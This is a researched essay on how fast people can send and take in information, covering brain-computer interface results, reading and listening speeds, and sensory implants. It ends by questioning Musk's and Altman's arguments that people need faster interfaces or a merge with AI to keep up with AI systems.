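Elon Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. They call the belief in a much faster inner life the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person can do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second. Having all those options can feel like being able to carry them out at once, but people can do only one at a time.

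Results from implants are consistent with the prediction so far. Neuralink's fastest typists, at 40 words per minute, produce about 3.3 text bits per second, and the fastest published speech decoders produce 4 to 5. Both are well below the 13 bits per second of conversation. The record cursor score of 11.32 bits per second is close to 10, but a Neuralink employee scored 17.1 with a mouse in the same game, so 10 bits per second is not an upper limit even for hand control.

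This evidence is a weak test of whether the limit lies in the person, because noisy recordings, decoding errors and weak muscles still slow implant users down. Testing whether people can communicate faster than they speak would require an interface that is faster than speech.

Ordinary conversation gives better evidence that thinking takes time. Bergey and DeDeo found that the word after an "um", "uh" or "like" carried 1.7 bits more information than it otherwise would have. Longer pauses also tended to come before less predictable words, and speakers took longer to say the same word when it was less predictable. Slowing down may help the listener, but a speaker who says "um" is usually still looking for the next word, and being able to speak faster or use an implant wouldn't help them find it sooner.

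### One thought at a time

Zheng and Meister attribute the slow rate mainly to people handling deliberate tasks one at a time. When two tasks compete, people must wait briefly before starting the second, a delay called the psychological refractory period. At a party, a listener can pick out one conversation from many but can't follow them all. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them simultaneously would give them a great advantage.

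Nobody knows what causes this limit. A shortage of neurons is an unlikely reason. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making needed only 2,000 neurons, whereas the human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains evolved to steer a body that can be in only one place at a time, and that abstract thought inherited this restriction. They also suggest that the prefrontal cortex needs so many neurons to switch rapidly between small tasks, as a driver does when looking from the road to the mirror to the speedometer. Most laboratory experiments repeat one simple task, so they would not reveal this switching.

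If the limit arises before the activity that an implant records, extra electrodes will only give a clearer recording of the same slow sequence of choices. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can bypass the limit on conscious thought. That is plausible, but the mechanism behind the limit is unknown, so nobody can rule out a way around it.

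### Unconscious control of movement

The main published criticism comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), the two neuroscientists accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information people process. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including unconscious tasks such as standing, walking and recovering from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

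Zheng and Meister's discussion of unconscious processing mainly addresses the idea that people absorb large amounts of visual detail without noticing. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes. Because the kittens tilted their heads, they saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex adapted. Learning that the range had shrunk requires only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This calculation is a good answer to claims about hidden visual memories, but it has no bearing on how much information it takes to keep a person upright.

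Matt Angle of Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in high-capacity implants, gives a rough figure for movement. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, imagines 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, with an update ten times per second:

14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely at every moment. Real joints move smoothly and together, so the true information rate of posture is lower. But people control many joints much more finely than ten positions allow.

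The disagreement is largely about what to count. In Angle's example, a player sees pictures of cats and dogs and throws a ball into the left basket for a cat and the right one for a dog. The decision is worth one bit per picture, but a good throw also depends on a stream of signals between the eyes, brain and muscles. Zheng and Meister count the decision, while their critics also want to count the control of the throw.

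An interface for moving a robotic arm or exoskeleton might therefore use more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister think most paralysed people could instead give a robot spoken commands and let it work out the details, since most can still speak. Angle replies that people want to control their own movements, and that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. Whether spoken commands are enough depends on whether someone wants the result or the activity. Either way, extra bandwidth for controlling an arm would not help a person decide what to write.

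### How fast is inner speech?

Zheng and Meister's estimates all come from people using their natural bodies for fixed tasks. Jiang points out that this doesn't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that the body can't express. Inner speech is the obvious place to look for such a stream.

The highest figure, about 4,000 words per minute (equivalent to 333 text bits per second), comes from *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*. Participants solved verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded small movements of their speech muscles. They then reported the fragments of inner speech they remembered using and expanded them into full statements of how they had solved the problem. The speed comes from counting the words in the expanded statements. But a single inner word, such as "opposite", might expand into a sentence of explanation, most of which the person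 composed later. The result suggests that thought can be very condensed, but it doesn't show that anyone produced 4,000 words in a minute.

A more direct method is to have people say a phrase silently and then aloud, pressing a key at the start and end each time. Inner speech timed this way has not been significantly faster than speaking aloud on average, though some people were faster silently and others aloud. Pressing the keys takes time and people have to judge when a silent phrase ends, so a modest difference could be hard to detect, but a tenfold difference should have been obvious.

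Wordless thought could be faster, but it is harder to time. Someone may feel that they have grasped a whole argument at once, yet need several minutes to explain it. They may have had some of the explanation in mind from the start and worked out the rest while explaining it. Until researchers can separate the two, fast wordless thought remains possible but unsupported by evidence.

### Large gains at first, then smaller ones

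Jiang expects faster interfaces to bring large gains at first and smaller ones later. At first, an implant can bypass damaged nerves, reduce the effort of moving and correct decoding errors. Once these problems are solved, the user still has to form an intention, choose the words and check the output.

In Foley and colleagues' phone experiment, composing a sentence took about 12 seconds longer than copying one, which gives a rough idea of where the gains might shrink. Suppose someone needs 12 seconds to think of a ten-word sentence and then enters it at a steady speed:

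| Entry speed, words per minute | Entry time, seconds | Total time, seconds | Overall words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75 | 87 | 7 |
| 40 | 15 | 27 | 22 |
| 160 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 38 |
| 1,600 | 0.4 | 12.4 | 48 |

Increasing the interface's speed from 8 to 160 words per minute makes a person more than five times as fast overall, but a further increase to 1,600 adds only about a quarter. Even with an instantaneous interface, overall speed could not exceed 50 words per minute. Many everyday messages take less thought, and with two seconds of thinking, going from 160 to 1,600 would more than double the overall speed. People also plan one part of a sentence while entering another, so at slow speeds some of the thinking adds no extra time.

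The gains for people with paralysis fall on the early part of this curve. T15 went from about 7 words per minute through an interpreter to 56 with his implant. A healthy person who can already dictate starts much further along the curve.

Jiang also argues from evolution. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed reason is that muscles work at similar speeds across mammals, and the brain's timing has to match theirs. If so, the brain didn't evolve to produce a stream of intentions far faster than the body can carry out. This makes a thousandfold gain seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a twofold or fivefold one. Jiang doesn't estimate where the gains level off and treats the speed of any hidden stream of intentions as an empirical question.

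### Signals that nobody chose to send

An interface might avoid the delay of slow choices by using signals that people don't send deliberately. Jiang lists several that better recordings could reveal, including attention, fatigue, emotion, responses to errors and movements the person is preparing. There is no reason to expect these signals to be limited to 10 bits per second. In *SONIC*, the rate measured in sheep was far higher, although the sheep weren't trying to communicate.

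But much of what the brain processes is information about the outside world. A microphone could have recorded the tones played to the sheep far more accurately than an implant, and a camera can record what a person is looking at. The signals that only the brain can supply are about the person's own state, such as whether a result surprised them or which option they prefer, and their bit rates may be low.

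Error responses show how much such a signal could help. The example speller used earlier makes 75 selections per minute with 90 percent accuracy. If it could tell from the user's brain activity, perfectly and instantly, whether each selection was wrong, it would gain 0.47 bits per selection, or about 0.6 bits per second. The speller could then delete every mistake itself, and the user would no longer need to select backspace. Output would rise from 60 to 67.5 correct characters per minute, a gain of 12.5 percent. With imperfect detection the gain would be smaller, because the speller would sometimes delete correct letters.

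Decoding a user's preferences could save more time. If a language model suggests five phrases, picking one takes at most 2.3 bits, but the phrase may contain 30 characters. A decoder that detected which phrase the user liked could enter it without a deliberate selection. The user would still have to read the suggestions, and this reading time is why SpeakFaster gave little or no benefit to people typing by hand on a phone.

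Jiang calls an interface that reads such signals a "side-channel probe". It might pick up an emotion that the person doesn't want to make public, so Jiang doesn't count its output as communication until the person has confirmed it. Confirmation takes time, and the person has more to check when the interface reads more of the brain.

This standard is right for messages, especially ones with consequences, but the user need not approve every signal separately. A user could decide once to let error responses delete letters, see the results on the screen and switch the feature off if it worked badly. The error response would not be a message, but it would help the user write the intended text, so the gain should count toward the intended output rate.

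People already rely on partly automatic signals in conversation. Bergey and DeDeo found that listeners say "yeah", "mhm" or something similar about every 23 seconds on average. The speaker's words tend to become more predictable just before such a response and less predictable afterwards, which suggests that these responses help speakers judge when to move on to something new. A computer that detected boredom or confusion might similarly adjust an explanation, and this feedback would be useful even at a fraction of a bit per second.

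When a system infers a preference that the person has not expressed, and acts on it or passes it to someone else, that information should not count towards the speed at which the person can communicate, because they did not send it. A high bit rate for such inferences would be a privacy problem.

### An experiment that could locate the limit

Researchers could test whether the interface or the person sets the limit by varying the interface for the same person. A participant with a fast speech implant could use it with a quarter, half and all of the electrodes, practising for several weeks with each. If output kept rising with the number of electrodes when the participant composed sentences live, the interface would still be the limit. If that output levelled off while the decoder kept improving on copied sentences, the limit would probably be in composing.

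The task would have to separate the participant's information from what the language model supplies. For example, researchers could show the participant one of 1,024 similar pictures, chosen at random, and have them describe it until a listener can pick it out. Each correct identification conveys 10 bits, however many words it takes, and a language model could not predict which picture was chosen. Healthy volunteers could do the same task by speaking and by typing. The time participants spend looking at the picture before they begin would have to be measured separately, because it depends on perception rather than output.

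If implant users sustained 30 or 40 bits per second on this task while healthy speakers remained near 10, the telephone prediction would be wrong, and the limit would have been in people's natural bodies. If both groups levelled off at similar rates, and adding electrodes did not raise the implant users' rate, Zheng and Meister's account would be much stronger. Today's speech implants are probably too slow for this comparison, since their users are still slower than healthy speakers.

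A further test should check whether an implant can carry information in parallel with the hands. Participants would describe pictures through the implant while pressing keys in response to random lights, and the researchers would add up the information from both. If the total exceeded the best rate for either task alone, the implant would have added capacity. The closest result so far comes from *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface*, in which people used a BCI while balancing balls with both hands. Using the BCI did not measurably slow the ball task on any of three days. But the researchers had told participants to keep a steady pace instead of going as fast as they could, and had chosen the task partly because it needs little planning of separate actions. People can often walk and talk at the same time for the same reason, and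 composing two messages at once would be a much harder test.

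## How fast a person can take information in

A person using a computer also has to understand what it returns. Adults read English at about 20 text bits per second, which is faster than they speak and four to five times as fast as they type. Brain stimulation through the scalp has so far delivered only a few bits per minute. Implants can restore part of a lost sense, but nobody has used one to give a person a new fact or skill.

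### Reading and listening rates

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute. Reading aloud averaged 183 words per minute.

Textbooks used to put silent reading at about 300 words per minute. Brysbaert traces that number partly to short tests with easy texts. In one, students had less than two minutes to work through a series of 30-word paragraphs and find the word that didn't fit in each. They read at 309 words per minute. A similar test with harder paragraphs and a ten-minute limit gave 212 words per minute.

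Zheng and Meister list reading at 28 to 45 bits per second, which would take 336 to 540 words per minute at one bit per character. Brysbaert's average reading speeds are lower and give 20 to 22 bits per second. Even so, the average reader takes in text about 4.6 times as fast as the average keyboard user types it, and about 30 times as fast as EEG users spelled a set phrase without cues.

Listeners usually have to accept the speaker's pace. Audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words per minute, or 12 to 15 text bits per second, but people can follow faster speech. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman et al., 2021) compared reading and listening in the same people, who read at an average of 269 words per minute. They understood speech well at 270 words per minute, but their comprehension fell steeply at 315. The similar speeds suggest that reading and listening share a limit on how fast people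 process language.

That limit might come from silently pronouncing the words. In *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, people read silently at an average of 422 syllables per minute and could articulate at most about 400. But people who could articulate faster did not tend to read faster, so the similar averages don't establish that silent pronunciation limits reading speed.

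### Speed reading and fast playback

In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on speed reading and concluded that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed from about 250 words per minute and still understand the text as well. Speed-reading courses nonetheless promise much higher rates with no loss of understanding.

Eye movements are one limit on reading speed. A reader's eyes pause four or five times per second, and the reader sees seven or eight letters clearly during each pause. Four pauses per second with seven letters each would give 1,680 letters per minute, or 280 words if each word takes up six characters including the space.

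Some apps remove the need for eye movements by flashing one word at a time in the same place. *Is there a Speed-Accuracy Trade-off in Reading?* (Schwalm, 2025) cites an experiment in which people read short sentences this way at a median of 790 words per minute. But the method severely impairs comprehension of whole paragraphs. Readers need time to connect each sentence to the ones before it, and they can't go back to a word they misunderstood.

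Smaller gains seem possible. Schwalm had students read personal stories while a highlight moved down the page one line at a time at a set speed, then asked four-option multiple-choice questions. The 42 students in the analysis averaged 273 words per minute at their own pace and answered 56 percent of the questions correctly. Their scores stayed between 56 and 58 percent at speeds up to 360 words per minute, then fell to 49 percent at 405. At the higher speeds, they skipped more words and reread less.

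After correction for the 25 percent score expected from guessing, the students' learning per minute was about 36 percent higher at 360 words per minute than at their own pace, but only about 15 percent higher at 405. The stories were easy, at roughly a sixth-grade level, and people reading in a second language understood less with even moderate increases in speed. *Testing the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Reading* (Schwalm, Radach and Kuperman, 2026) also reports that naturally fast readers maintained comprehension better at high speeds. None of the speeds was double the students' own pace, so the experiment doesn't contradict the conclusion of Rayner and colleagues.

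Recorded lectures give similar results. Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in double time*, showed 231 students two lectures with slides and tested them immediately afterwards. Students scored 65 percent after watching at normal speed, 62 percent at double speed (314 to 332 words per minute) and 55 percent at two and a half times normal speed. Students who had not watched the lectures scored 41 percent, so watching at double speed produced 21 of the 24 percentage points gained at normal speed, in half the time.

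Other experiments have found larger losses. Marcus Pearce, a cognitive scientist writing in ScienceAlert, describes a review of 24 studies that found very small losses at up to 1.5 times normal speed but moderate to large ones at double speed and above. Pearce estimates that a class averaging 75 percent at normal speed would lose 2 percentage points at 1.5 times that speed and 17 at 2.5 times. The participants generally could not choose their speed. Moul (2025), in *Watching Videos At Higher Speeds May Save Time*, quotes the researchers' point that people who can pause and rewind might avoid some of the loss.

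The table converts these speeds to text bits per second.

| Channel | Words per minute | Text bits per second | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook | 140–180 | 12–15 | Normal |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 20 | Normal |
| Silent reading, fiction | 260 | 22 | Normal |
| Speeded speech | 270 | 23 | Still good |
| Speeded speech | 315 | 26 | Falls steeply |
| Lecture video at double speed | 314–332 | 26–28 | Slightly lower |
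| Paced reading | 360 | 30 | Same as at own pace |
| Paced reading | 405 | 34 | Lower |

The bit rates describe the text that people saw or heard. They remember much less of it, as the students' scores indicate.

### Megabits at the eye

Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second, five million times the rate of reading. They get this figure by multiplying a million nerve fibres by 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike. The eye's light-detecting cone cells could supply 16 times as much, so the retina compresses the signal heavily before it leaves the eye.

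Most of the optic nerve's capacity carries visual detail that doesn't matter to a reader. Printing a page in another typeface, for example, would change thousands of pixels in a scan of it but leave the text the same. Suppose the page contains 400 words, or 2,000 characters. A black-and-white scan with a million pixels takes up a million bits uncompressed, which the optic nerve could carry in a hundredth of a second. The text contains only about 2,000 bits, yet the average person needs about 100 seconds to read it.

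The eye also sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. Someone who stares at one letter on this page can recognize just a few letters on either side. The whole scene still feels sharp because people find detail wherever they look. Even within the sharp area, they have to pay attention to an object to notice and remember it. So a larger or sharper screen doesn't make people read much faster, even though it sends more data to the eye.

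Pictures can sometimes convey a point faster than text. In an old experiment, people named two drawings after seeing them for half a second, which works out to about 40 bits per second. A graph can show immediately that a price has doubled, but understanding why may take as long as reading an explanation.

### Messages through the scalp

Researchers have also sent information directly into the brain without surgery. The usual method is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head produces short magnetic pulses that cause electric currents in the cortex below. A pulse can make a person see a flash of light if the coil is over the visual cortex, or make a hand jerk if it is over the motor cortex.

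Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, used flashes to send words from India to France. The sender imagined moving the hands for a one and the feet for a zero, and an EEG system detected which. A computer emailed each bit to Strasbourg, where a robot turned the coil to control whether its pulses produced a flash. The receiver wore earplugs and an eye mask, so that the coil's sound and movement couldn't reveal the bit, and said aloud whether they had seen a flash.

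The link ran at 2 bits per minute. The EEG side could manage 3, so the stimulation side was slightly slower. The word "hola" took 20 bits, which the researchers sent seven times so that a majority vote could correct errors. At that rate, the 140 bits would take 70 minutes. The receiver got 11 percent of the bits wrong in that transmission and 4 percent in another, which reduces the information rate to about 1.0 and 1.5 bits per minute, respectively. Reading is about 600 times faster than even the full 2 bits per minute.

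In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014), Rao, Stocco and colleagues stimulated the receiver's motor cortex instead. The sender watched a computer game and imagined a hand movement to fire a cannon. This triggered a pulse that made the receiver's hand jerk and press a touchpad in another building. The receiver couldn't see the game and didn't need to understand the command. For safety, the researchers left at least 20 seconds between pulses, so the link could carry at most 3 bits per minute.

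Later experiments used more elaborate tasks but equally simple messages. In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (2015), a person answered yes or no by looking at one of two flickering lights, and each answer could take up to 20 seconds. In *BrainNet* (2018), by Linxing Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, two senders gave a receiver yes-or-no advice on whether to rotate a falling block in a game. Five groups averaged 81.25 percent accuracy, and the receivers learned which sender to trust.

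A faster EEG speller would not help much, because the receiver would still get only one flash or hand movement at a time. Shortening the gaps between pulses would raise the rate, subject to safety limits, but one flash per second would carry at most 1 bit per second. Anyone who can see a screen would receive a word much faster by reading it.

### Implants that restore a sense

Cochlear implants are the most successful devices for sending information into the nervous system. A processor worn on the head splits sound into frequency bands, and up to about 22 electrodes in the inner ear stimulate the auditory nerve, using different electrodes for different bands. The sound is much coarser than in normal hearing, so music and noisy rooms are difficult. But in a quiet room, many users can follow ordinary speech, which carries about 13 text bits per second.

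Cochlear implants can convey speech with so few electrodes because speech remains understandable without fine frequency detail, and because the signal enters a pathway the brain already uses for hearing. Users still need practice to make sense of the new sound.

Vision is harder to restore. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells die but the cells that form the optic nerve survive. A retinal implant stimulates the surviving cells with a pattern based on a camera image. It has far fewer electrodes than the optic nerve has fibres, and each electrode tends to activate many cells at once. Zheng and Meister call the approach "altogether unsuccessful", since all the implanted patients remained legally blind and the main companies had closed. That judgement is now too harsh, because in 2025 researchers testing PRIMA, a light-powered chip under the retina, reported improvements in most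 participants with advanced macular degeneration. These participants could read more letters on an eye chart than before, though their sight was still far from normal.

Touch implants help people control a robotic arm. Sensors in the robot's fingers detect contact, and electrodes in the touch area of the cortex make the user feel it. Jiang cites an experiment in which this feedback improved control. The signal may carry little more than the timing and force of contact, but without it the user has to judge the grip by eye. Its usefulness depends more on good timing than on a high bit rate.

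Zheng and Meister propose a different solution for blindness, in which a computer could recognize the objects and people in front of a blind person and describe them aloud. This would not require surgery. They note that such a device was already practical in 2018, and computer vision has improved greatly since. A description may be all the user needs to read a letter, find a door or learn who has entered a room.

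Spoken description works less well when things move quickly. "There's a bicycle coming from your left" takes 2.6 seconds to say at 160 words per minute, during which a bicycle at 18 kilometres per hour travels 13 metres. Even if the sentence is spoken at 275 words per minute, the bicycle travels more than 7 metres. Speech also competes with the sounds that blind people use to find their way, and the computer has to select what to mention, whereas a sighted person can look around and notice something they wouldn't have thought to ask about. People may also want to see a face or a landscape for its own sake, and a description can't replace that experience.

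### Writing in knowledge

A sensory implant supplies a signal that the user's brain has to interpret. Someone who hears a lecture through a cochlear implant still has to understand and remember it. Writing knowledge directly into the brain would skip those steps, so the person would know the content of the lecture without having heard it.

Rao and colleagues suggest that direct transfer between brains might pass on skills that language can't, since a surgeon or violinist can't fully describe how to move the fingers. Jiang argues that such skills are particularly hard to copy. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, developed over years of practice. The same activity in another person's brain would control a different body. Stimulation might speed up learning by giving better feedback, but the learner would still have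 to practise.

Jiang leaves open whether facts and concepts would be easier to write into the brain. The difficulty is storing the information there, not the amount of it. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories in the strengths of its roughly 100 trillion connections. An electrode makes nearby neurons fire, but it can't set the strengths of chosen connections, and nobody knows which ones would have to change for a person to learn a given fact.

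Experiments on rats come closest to transferring memory. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* (2019) describes one in which researchers recorded activity in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, while trained rats performed short-term memory tasks. Stimulating untrained rats with the recorded patterns improved their performance on the tasks, which is evidence that some useful activity can carry over from one brain to another. But the researchers had chosen the tasks and could record the relevant pattern from a trained animal. They know of no pattern they could record in one person and use to teach another a French verb or a legal argument.

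## Would a faster brain interface let people keep pace with AI?

Elon Musk argues that people need brain implants because AI can communicate far faster than they can. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he described a future in which a friendly AI gets bored waiting for a person to produce a few words. If the AI communicates at terabits per second and the person at bits per second, he said, "it's like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach a megabit per second in about five years. At one bit per character of text, a megabit per second would be 12 million words per minute.

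### The case for merging with AI

In an earlier version of the argument, which Teslarati quotes, Musk compared typing at 10 bits per second with a computer's trillion bits per second. He suggested that a faster interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep powerful AI doing what people want, and the usefulness problem is presumably what useful work would be left for people.

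Musk gave a higher figure for peak human output, about 100 bits per second, in a September 2026 interview with CCTV, China's state broadcaster. He put human input at one or a few megabits per second, mainly because of the eyes. He said any technology that speeds up human communication will improve the alignment between people and machines, meaning how well AI systems' behaviour matches what people want. According to 每经网's report on the interview, *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he repeated the comparison with a tree. He also conceded that today's devices fall far short of the interface he has in mind, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

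Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason in his essay *The Merge* (2017). If people and AI both want to be the dominant species, he wrote, they will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He thought people could merge with AI by plugging electrodes into their brains or, without surgery, by becoming close friends with a chatbot, and that phones and social media had already started it.

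Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which develops brain interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize "human ability, agency, and experience", using interfaces with much higher bandwidth. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, co-founder Alex Blania says that a device to help people imagine and understand more is as important as artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, because the device would make AGI meaningful to them. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Neither source gives a target in bits per second.

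The idea also has supporters outside these companies. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

None of these statements explains in detail how a merge would work. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a forum post that collects arguments on both sides, looked for such an explanation and couldn't find one. The most natural reading of Musk's version has four steps:

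1. When people work with AI, their slow output is the bottleneck.
2. A brain interface can make their output much faster than speech.
3. Faster output would give people more influence over what AI does.
4. That influence would keep people in control of AI that is more capable than they are.

### How fast AI writes

A language model's writing speed depends on its size and the hardware, but 100 tokens per second is a convenient round figure. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 4,500 words per minute for one copy, and a company can run many copies at once.

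| Channel | Words per minute | Text bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Example EEG speller | 12 | 1 |
| Average keyboard typist | 52 | 4.3 |
| Speech | 160 | 13 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 20 |
| One AI copy at 100 tokens per second | 4,500 | 375 |
| 1,000 AI copies | 4.5 million | 375,000 |

A single copy writes about 28 times as fast as a person speaks and 375 times as fast as the example speller. Both ratios are far smaller than the trillionfold gap between bits and terabits. Musk's trillion bits per second is a raw data rate, like the 200 megabits per second that Neuralink's N1 implant records. Producing a trillion bits of text per second would take about 2.7 billion copies writing at once.

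Musk's figure of 100 bits per second for people is also hard to reconcile with measured output. It would equal 1,200 words per minute, more than seven times the speed of speech. The figure may come from counting eight bits per character, as plain text files do. By that count, speech at 160 words per minute is 107 bits per second, but most of those bits are predictable and carry no new information for the listener.

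A person would have to communicate 28 times as fast as speech to match the writing speed of one copy of an AI, and 28,000 times as fast to match a thousand copies. No plausible interface would let people keep pace in that literal sense. A more useful question is whether a faster interface would help them direct AI.

### Is human output the bottleneck?

Musk's own figures suggest that people often have output capacity to spare. He told Fridman that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, since nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in 24 hours. A token carries more than one bit, but the estimate is reasonable, because one bit of text per second for a whole day is about 17,000 words, or an hour and 48 minutes of continuous talking. Someone who can speak at 13 bits per second but averages less than one uses that capacity less than 8 percent of the time. They spend the rest sleeping,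 listening, reading, working with their hands and thinking. T15, the speech implant user who kept a full-time job, produced text during only about 15 percent of the hours his system was on.

Whether the person's output is the bottleneck depends on the task. Suppose someone gives an AI system a 50-word instruction, the AI works for ten minutes, and the person spends five minutes planning the request and checking the result. In a quicker exchange, the person gives a ten-word instruction, the AI answers in two seconds, and the person needs five seconds to take in the answer.

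| How the person gives the instruction | Longer task, minutes | Quick exchange, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Example EEG speller | 19.2 | 57 |
| Average keyboard typist | 16.0 | 19 |
| Speech | 15.3 | 11 |
| Instantaneous interface | 15.0 | 7 |

Compared with speech, an instantaneous interface would shorten the longer task by only 2 percent. It would shorten the quick exchange by about a third, a noticeable gain for someone who has hundreds of them a day. If AI did its ten minutes of work instantly, the longer task would still take five minutes, nearly all of it planning and checking.

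Checking AI's work is a problem because AI writes much faster than people read. One copy of an AI could write 270,000 words in an hour, which would take an average reader 19 hours to read. Someone who did nothing but read could cover about 5 percent of one copy's output, or 0.005 percent of the output of a thousand copies.

In the CCTV interview, Musk predicted that one person would be able to run hundreds or thousands of robots and AI agents. If 1,000 agents each asked for a yes-or-no decision once a minute, the person would have to send at most 17 bits per second, a little more than ordinary speech. But if each request took 20 words to explain, the person would have to read 20,000 words per minute, 84 times the average reading speed. The agents could group similar requests or ask only about serious matters. The person would then depend on the agents' judgement of what is serious, and a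 faster brain interface wouldn't make that judgement more reliable.

Musk's argument is stronger when people know what they want but find it hard to put into words. He says that in conversation, a speaker compresses an idea into a few syllables and hopes the listener can reconstruct it, and a lot is lost on the way. An architect who can picture a room might need several minutes to describe it and would still leave out most of the picture.

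However, AI can already get around some of this difficulty by showing the architect 16 drawings, then 16 variations on the one they choose, and so on. Five rounds take five clicks, or 20 bits, and can distinguish about a million possibilities (16⁵). The architect needs time to look at the drawings, but also sees what the room would look like, which may change their mind. An interface that read the mental picture directly would be faster only if the picture already contained the details.

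### Can an interface beat speech?

No brain interface has yet let anyone communicate faster than a healthy speaker. T15's everyday average was 56 words per minute, about a third the speed of speech. Musk's forecast of a megabit per second by about August 2029 would require the best cursor score of 2026 to rise roughly 88,000-fold in less than three years. Neuralink's best score rose by about a fifth between June 2024 and October 2026.

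Better hardware might bring faster progress. Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons without inserting electrodes into the brain. According to Core Memory, the company's first approach combines ultrasound, which can penetrate many centimetres into tissue, with proteins that would make neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins into neurons, but it would probably use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and treating one adult might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

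Another start-up, Aleph, uses ultrasound to track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of blood vessels in a living person's brain, made through the intact skull. The company says that 1,000 electrodes cover at most 0.001 percent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could record a million points throughout it. Wide coverage might help a decoder identify what someone is thinking about. But blood flow responds to neural activity over seconds, so this method would be poorly suited to rapid output.

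*Not Prosthetics*, a forum post, estimates that an interface would need a few hundred million connections to exchange signals with the brain the way parts of the brain do with each other, whereas Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes. An implant with that many connections would need optical fibres, an external power supply and probably liquid cooling. The post argues that regulators would be unlikely to approve permanent cables and pipes coming out of a patient's head.

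Even if engineers solved these problems, Zheng and Meister's evidence that people make deliberate choices at about 10 bits per second suggests that people couldn't use the extra capacity. In *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere*, Serruya (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that the brain's speed depends on how all its circuits work together and that a faster connection to a computer wouldn't change those circuits. Serruya compares relying on a faster interface to giving a solo violinist more strings after noticing that an orchestra makes fuller music.

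Serruya argues in part that most neurons can't fire more than about 200 times per second. That alone doesn't limit the bit rate, because millions of neurons working in parallel could carry an enormous amount of information. Zheng and Meister's measurements of what people can do are therefore stronger evidence against a very large gain from a faster interface.

Musk also suggested to Fridman that having to compress ideas may be helpful because it makes people work out what matters most. He said people would probably become "far more verbose" if they could communicate faster, and compared this to phone apps that take up megabytes to do what programs once did in a few kilobytes. A tenfold increase in bit rate could therefore bring much less than a tenfold increase in useful content.

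### Does faster output bring more influence?

People can influence AI a great deal with very little output. The instruction "Don't spend money without asking me" takes about two seconds to say and can apply to a thousand agents for a year. Speaking ten times as fast would save less than two seconds. It matters more that the rule is good and that the agents follow it.

Musk's advice to young people in the CCTV interview is consistent with this. He recommended a broad education in the arts, science and engineering, because people who know more can ask AI better questions. On this view, people get more from AI by working out what to ask for, which a faster interface wouldn't do for them.

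In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body, at much lower risk and cost. The eye already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and a large part of the brain specializes in extracting meaning from that data. Sending in more would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the rest of the brain could also process it faster. Upgrading the rest of the brain would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, which would not need to be inside someone's head.

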